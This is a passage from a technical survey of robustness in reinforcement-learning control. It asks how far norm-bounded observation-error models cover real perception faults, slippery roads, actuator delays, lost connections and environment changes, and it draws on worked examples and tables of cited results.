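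Real perception errors lie somewhere between random noise and an attack. Nobody designs them to cause a failure, but they tend to happen in difficult scenes, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus, and those scenes may also leave the car little room for error.

Hanselmann and colleagues ran an adversarial search for the most harmful errors that EMPERROR, a realistic error model, could generate within one, two or three standard deviations of its typical error patterns. They tested a planner that had learned by imitating human drivers. The table shows the share of scenes in which its planned path would hit something within three seconds.

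| Detector imitated | Typical errors | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest increase was 85%, for BEVFormer. The harmful errors were no larger than DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, so a limit on size alone wouldn't have separated them from ordinary errors. This adversary is also bounded, but the bound applies to patterns of error that a detector plausibly makes, including missed objects and false detections, which makes it a much better model of sensing failures than a ball around the true state.

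The team searched for harmful errors instead of drawing them at random, so the increase doesn't measure how often such collisions happen. The test also covered only one simple planner and didn't let it correct its path as new observations arrived.

### Does norm-bounded training help against fog and blur?

Even if natural errors don't fit inside the bound, training a network on worst-case perturbations might make it more robust in general. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, using simulated natural corruptions such as fog, blur and low contrast, and their results conflict.

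*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training against maximum-norm perturbations can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast, but acknowledges two earlier studies that found improvements on other sets of images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) argues against the widespread view that adversarial training is useless or harmful for these corruptions, and reports good results with a plain version of it. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes that adversarially trained classifiers seem more robust to many image changes, but cites benchmarks of natural changes on which they are no more accurate.

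It makes sense that fog and contrast are difficult cases. Reducing an image's contrast by 30% around medium grey lowers a white pixel from 1.0 to 0.85, a change 38 times as large as the usual bound of 1/255. It also shifts large areas in the same direction, while a network trained on tiny worst-case perturbations may mainly learn to ignore fine patterns.

Tests on policies support this explanation. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) calculated the smallest perturbations that changed the decisions of Atari-playing policies. For adversarially trained policies, these perturbations were concentrated more in low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image. Such policies are therefore more sensitive to gradual changes, and the effect of fog is largely of this kind.

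In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested simple changes to the whole screen. In the game JamesBond, shifting the image by one pixel reduced the policy's score by 87%, and rotating it by 1.6 degrees reduced the score by 64%. An attack designed to find the smallest harmful change reduced it by 45%. A one-pixel shift is barely visible, but it can change a pixel at the edge of an object by nearly the full range of brightness, so it lies far outside a maximum-norm ball of radius 1/255. Adversarially trained policies, including some with certificates, were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes.

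On balance, norm-bounded training can't be relied on to protect a robot from natural corruptions, and it may do harm. But the evidence on policies is thin because it comes from one author's work on video games. The camera never moves in those games, so a policy has no reason to learn to tolerate a shifted image. A robot policy trained with varied camera positions might react quite differently.

### Errors that do fit the bound

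The norm-bounded model suits simple, well-calibrated sensors much better than it suits object detection. An encoder that divides a full turn of a joint into 4,096 steps rounds the angle to within 0.044 degrees. If the software calculates the joint's speed from two readings 10 milliseconds apart, the rounding error in the speed is at most 8.8 degrees per second. Both limits follow from the sensor's design, so an engineer can choose ε without guessing. Small position errors from a motion-capture system can also fit a bound, as long as the cameras don't lose the markers.

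For such sensors, the adversary's lack of realism is an advantage because the engineer doesn't have to know whether the errors are random, constant or related to the robot's movement. The worst case covers every sequence within the bound. Zhang and colleagues define an adversary whose choice depends only on the current state, but if the policy has no memory, their worst case also covers errors that build up over time within the bound. This follows from a standard result on Markov decision processes, which implies that an adversary with memory can't do more damage to such a policy than the best one without. For a policy with memory, the analysis has to include that memory in the state.

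Supporters of the model usually have this kind of error in mind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* presents the model as a way to describe natural sensor noise as well as attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that robust training can help when there is no adversary. In Humanoid, it raised the average reward with exact observations from 5,271 to as much as 6,624.

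But random noise often has no strict maximum. If a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution and ε is three standard deviations, 0.27% of readings fall outside the bound. At 100 readings a second, one falls outside about every four seconds. With ε at five standard deviations, this happens about every five hours. A brief, slight excess will rarely cause a failure, but the certificate does not strictly apply to a run that contains one.

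For errors without a useful maximum size, a bound on their probability may work better. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) analyzes how far the observation model can deviate from the one a policy was designed for before the policy's expected reward falls by more than a chosen amount. In its "sticky" version, the deviation is a lasting change in the observation model, as when a sensor degrades.

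Suppose a policy is designed for a detector that misses 2% of buses. If the perturbation bound limits changes in probability, a bound of 3 percentage points would cover a detector that misses 5%, including misses in unaltered images. But a POMDP treats observations as independent given the state. To represent a detector that misses the same bus for 14 frames in a row, an engineer would have to add the cause, such as glare, to the state.

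## Can a bound on observation errors cover dynamics errors and environment changes?

A bound on observation errors can protect against some dynamics errors. For example, a car that allows for overestimating the distance to a bus will brake early, which also helps if the road turns out to be slippery. But the bound has to grow with speed, a sensing error on the same slippery road can use up the extra stopping distance, and no such bound can protect a vehicle that stops receiving its commands.

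### How an observation error can imitate a dynamics error

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the adversary falsifies only the policy's observations, so it can affect the car only by changing the policy's action.

Suppose the real transition dynamics are T̃, while training assumed T. For a policy that picks a single action π(s) in each state, the adversary can reproduce the dynamics error in state s only if some permitted report ŝ satisfies

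T(· | s, π(ŝ)) = T̃(· | s, π(s))

The action the policy takes on the false report must have the same effect under the assumed dynamics as the intended action has under the real ones. If such a report exists in every state the machine reaches, and the reward depends only on those states, a certified lower bound on the total reward also holds under T̃, because the adversary's worst case gives no more reward than this imitation.

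Suppose a robot arm covers half the remaining distance to an object at each step, but a worn motor halves each movement, so the arm covers only a quarter. An adversary could make a healthy arm move the same way by halving the distance it observes. This takes an error of 20 centimetres when the object is 40 centimetres away, and 1 centimetre when it is 2 centimetres away. A 1-centimetre bound on observation errors therefore covers the worn motor only within 2 centimetres of the object. If somebody shoves the arm harder than its motors can push, no observation error can reproduce the motion, because no available action has that effect.

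It is easier to cover observation errors with a bound on dynamics errors than the other way around. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) treats a perturbed state as a special case of perturbed transitions. For example, a false observation that makes a policy steer left instead of right has the same effect as dynamics that make the car turn left when told to turn right. But such dynamics may be physically absurd, so a realistic range of masses and friction coefficients may not include them, and training on that range doesn't guarantee protection from observation errors.

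### Braking on a slippery road

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 16.4 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, ignoring any delay. On a road with a coefficient of 0.35, it needs 32.8 metres. A policy that waits until the last safe moment to brake on the first road would hit a stopped bus at 10.6 metres per second if it braked at the same distance on the second.

Now suppose the policy must stop in time on the dry road even if its sensors overestimate the distance to the bus by up to 16.4 metres. It has to brake fully once the reported distance falls to 32.8 metres, because the bus may be only 16.4 metres away. If the sensors are accurate, the car starts braking 32.8 metres from the bus, which is just enough to stop on the slippery road.

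The car can't use the same margin to cover both a slippery road and a sensor error. If the road is slippery and the sensors also overestimate the distance to the bus by 5 metres, the car starts braking 27.8 metres away and hits the bus at 5.9 metres per second. To cover both, the policy would have to tolerate an overestimate of 21.4 metres.

The required tolerance also grows with the square of the speed.

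| Speed | Stopping distance, friction 0.7 | Stopping distance, friction 0.35 | Range error the policy must tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 32.8 m | 16.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 65.5 m | 131.1 m | 65.5 m |

No small fixed ε works at every speed. With a tolerance of 16.4 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second on the slippery road would still hit the bus at 18.4 metres per second. A tolerance of 65.5 metres would require a car in slow traffic to stop about 65 metres behind the vehicle in front.

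An engineer could let the bound grow with speed, but to calculate it, she has to decide how low the friction might be. Once she has done that, it is simpler to vary the friction in the simulator.

Perfect information about the road doesn't necessarily help a policy that learned from a poor dynamics model. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) describes simulated driving over patches of ice, where including the true surface type in the policy's observations didn't necessarily make the policy more robust. The paper suggests this is because the policy had learned how to respond to each surface from the imperfect model, whose predictions differed from how the car really moved.

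### Lost connections and delays

In the Munich road test, the van twice lost its connection to the driving software while steering. An adversary that alters observations cannot reproduce this failure, because it can affect the van only by changing the policy's actions, and the van was no longer carrying them out.

The disconnected van would have left the road even if no false report could change its policy's actions, so robustness to false reports would not have helped. This holds even though a false report might trick the policy into commanding the same path. The van needed a second connection or a safe response in the steering hardware.

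Models of action errors are closer to this failure. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two. In one, a different and possibly harmful action replaces the chosen action with probability α at each step. In the other, an adversary adds a perturbation to the chosen action. The first resembles a lost connection, but lost connections usually persist, so a realistic model would need faults that last for many steps.

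Actuator delay is the dynamics error that an observation bound represents best. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the action taking effect now is the one the policy chose for the situation 0.1 seconds ago. An adversary who reports that old situation to the policy produces the same actions. At 20 metres per second, the adversary needs an ε of 2 metres, the same as for a sensor that is 0.1 seconds late.

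Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, found that observation delays and action delays reduced performance by similar amounts. They trained two learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a humanoid walk, with delays of up to 20 steps. They tested each policy with the same delay it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that training with one kind of delay protects against the other.

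### Does training against one kind of error help with the other?

The same team's benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, includes noisy, stuck and disconnected sensors as well as changes in friction, damping and body dimensions. Policies trained without these changes often failed completely when the team altered the physics. To measure transfer between sensor errors and physics changes, researchers also have to train a policy on one and test it on the other.

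In an early example, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues trained policies against norm-bounded attacks on the observed state, using the simulator's default physics, and then varied properties such as mass and friction. They report large gains over ordinary training on simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and hopping. They attribute the gains to the attacks tricking the policy into bad actions, so that it practises in situations it would otherwise rarely meet. Random forces may have helped the Sawyer arm in the same way.

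A newer test showed much less transfer. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the vision-language-action model π0 against errors in its inputs, its actions, or both, and tested them on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The action errors included random noise, sudden spikes and a constant bias, which represent problems such as worn actuators. The averages below are calculated from the published success rates.

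| Test | Ordinary π0 | Trained on input errors | Trained on action errors | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Six kinds of image error | 62.6% | 87.0% | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Five kinds of action error | 44.5% | 48.5% | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| External force | 37.1% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training on input errors raised success by 24 points under image errors but only 4 points under action errors. Most of the 4-point gain came from the constant bias, where success rose from 23% to 37%. Under an external force, which no version had trained on, the gain was less than 1 point.

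In the other direction, training on action errors didn't improve average success under image errors. Guo and colleagues argue that robustness to one type of error can benefit others, and they cite images with dead pixels, where training on action errors raised success from 21% to 41%. But the same training lowered success from 75% to 63% on shifted images and from 73% to 64% on rotated ones.

Even the 4-point gain may overstate what a norm bound achieves, because the training on input errors combined worst-case pixel noise of up to 8/255 with several other kinds of input change. The pixel noise may have contributed little to the gain.

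Correcting the commands directly can work much better. *RoboAda* describes a method that leaves the policy unchanged and compares the robot's commands with its actual movements. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the method increases the next commands. Under 11 simulated changes to the robot's physics, including weak joints, delays and hidden loads, the average success rate of five policies rose from 28% to 63%.

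With this method, π0 succeeded 83% of the time under systematic action errors, compared with 56% with Guo and colleagues' training on both kinds of error. Under sudden pushes, it succeeded only 35% of the time with this method, compared with 41% with theirs, presumably because a push is over before the method can learn much from it.

There is less evidence on whether training on varied dynamics also helps with observation errors. *Quantification before Selection* (2022) reports that simulated walking and hopping robots trained on varied physics tolerated noisy velocity readings better than robots trained with the comparison methods. But some robustness to both kinds of error may come from simpler or smoother behaviour. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025), policies trained to be predictable did better than the comparison policies under changed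 mass, action noise and small observation noise.

*Robust Predictable Control* (2021) describes testing much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier work did, because ordinary policies already tolerated the smaller ones. An adversarially trained policy that passes a test with small changes might therefore have passed without that training.

### Combined errors on a real walking robot

The best hardware evidence comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They attacked a walking policy that a team had used on the four-legged robot ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. Their adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation, send awkward steering commands and, in simulation only, push the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons.

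When the adversary combined false orientations with awkward commands, the real robot lost its balance if orientation errors could reach 3 degrees, but not if they were limited to 2 degrees. The simulated robot behaved the same way. Errors of this size are realistic, since motion capture showed that the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground.

In simulation, the adversary couldn't make the robot fall using only orientation errors, only commands or only forces, but it could using any two together. As in the braking example, a policy can tolerate an observation error by itself but fail when a disturbance happens at the same time. A certificate that covers only observation errors doesn't cover these combinations.

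The team then trained the policy further, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of ordinary random disturbances. Afterwards, the real robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance with the original policy. It also withstood new attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees.

This shows that adversarial training in simulation can help a real robot on slippery ground. It doesn't show that observation errors alone would have been enough, because Shi and colleagues also applied forces to the feet during training to imitate stumbling and slipping. Separating the effects would require training one copy of the policy with only orientation errors and another with only forces, then testing both on the wet whiteboard. Guo and colleagues' tests on a real arm have the same limitation. They disturbed the motor calibration and the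 communication link, but the robust version had trained on both input and action errors.

### The cost in normal performance

The car that tolerates a 16.4-metre overestimate starts braking twice as far from the bus on every dry road. Robust training doesn't always have such an obvious drawback. Guo and colleagues' training on input errors lowered success by about 1 point when there were no disturbances. Shi and colleagues' extra training changed ANYmal's average speed error by at most 0.008 metres per second on the four types of terrain they compared.

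Results for training against dynamics errors are also mixed. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) reports that a simulated running robot earned lower reward under normal physics and higher reward under changed physics. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no loss under normal physics on five simulated tasks.

The loss in performance probably depends on whether the same behaviour suits both conditions. A walking robot that recovers its balance well can use that skill everywhere, but a car that brakes early enough for ice loses time on dry roads unless it can tell icy roads from dry ones.

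### When the environment changes

Observations may still be accurate after the environment changes. The adversary's false reports lie in a ball around the true state, but the change moves the true state. Suppose someone lowers a robot's table by 2 centimetres and the software correctly reports the new height. The observation error is zero, but a certificate calculated from runs at the old height doesn't cover runs at the new one.

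An environment change acts like a small observation error only if the new observation is close to a familiar one and the right action stays the same. Guo and colleagues rely on the second condition in their training, where they assume that input errors leave the real situation unchanged, so the policy should act as before. That is reasonable for changes in lighting and irrelevant objects, and π0 succeeded in 94% and 93% of runs with these changes even without the extra training. Stronger lighting changes did much more harm in the LIBERO-Plus tests described earlier.

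The assumption fails for the lowered table. If the new image is within ε of the old one and a certificate guarantees the same action for both, the arm reaches for the old height and misses by 2 centimetres. A bound on the error in a separate position estimate is more useful. If the software still uses the old table height, its estimate is wrong by 2 centimetres, and an ε of 2 centimetres covers that error.

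An environment change can also leave the right action unchanged but be far too large for a pixel bound to cover. New lighting may shift the whole image by many times 1/255, and Korkmaz's video-game tests suggest that training for such a small bound can even backfire.

Roadworks, unfamiliar animals and other drivers' odd behaviour don't resemble small shifts of a known scene. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrates this with simulated robots that compete against each other. The attacker controls only its own body and can't alter its opponent's observations. It wins by moving in ways that confuse the opponent rather than by playing well. The opponent observes those movements accurately, so a bound on observation error holds even with ε = 0 but gives no protection.

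Robustness to observation attacks also didn't carry over well to new layouts in a test by Gu and colleagues. They varied a door's distance from the robot and its handle height together in one simulated task, and an object's position and colour together in another. A method that trains against a learned observation adversary was less stable than one that generates extra, varied training data. This is fairly weak evidence, because the changes were also present during training and the two methods differ in other ways.

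Training on changed situations is a more direct remedy. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person suddenly disturbed the target object while a robot was working. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials when its training included simulated runs with such disturbances, and in 25% when it didn't. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, so each version of the robot may have been tested in as few as 20 trials.

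### Which model fits which failure?

Four other models fit these failures better than a ball around the true observation:

- A disturbance bound limits the force that an adversary may apply to the robot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), simulated robots trained against such an adversary at their normal mass also did better with most combinations of changed mass and friction.
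- An uncertain-dynamics model gives a range for each physical property. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulated walker tested with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values.
- A missed-detection model specifies which objects can disappear from the software's output, and for how long.
- A scenario set lists changed situations, such as new layouts or ways that other drivers might behave.

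The sizes in the table come from the examples above and in the previous section.

| Failure | Can an observation bound represent it? | Size needed | Better-matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery road | Partly, as an overestimate of distance | 16.4 m at 15 m/s; 65.5 m at 30 m/s | Uncertain dynamics |
| Motor at half strength | Partly, if a false report leads to the same motion | Half the remaining distance in the arm example | Uncertain dynamics |
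| Push or gust | Only if the policy's own actions could have the same effect | Depends on the policy; none is enough beyond the motors' limits | Disturbance bound |
| Delayed brakes | Yes, as an out-of-date observation | 2 m for 0.1 s at 20 m/s | Uncertain dynamics that include delay |
| Lost connection while steering | No | None is enough | Disturbance bound on actions, with faults that last |
| Missed bus | Only if the bound lets whole objects disappear | The whole object | Missed-detection model |
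| Lowered table | Yes for a separate position estimate; not if the policy must respond to the new height | 2 cm for a table 2 cm lower | Scenario set with varied heights |
| New lighting | Yes, if the right action stays the same | Often many times 1/255 per pixel | Scenario set with varied lighting |
| Roadworks or unfamiliar behaviour | No, if the observation is accurate but the situation is new | None is enough | Scenario set |
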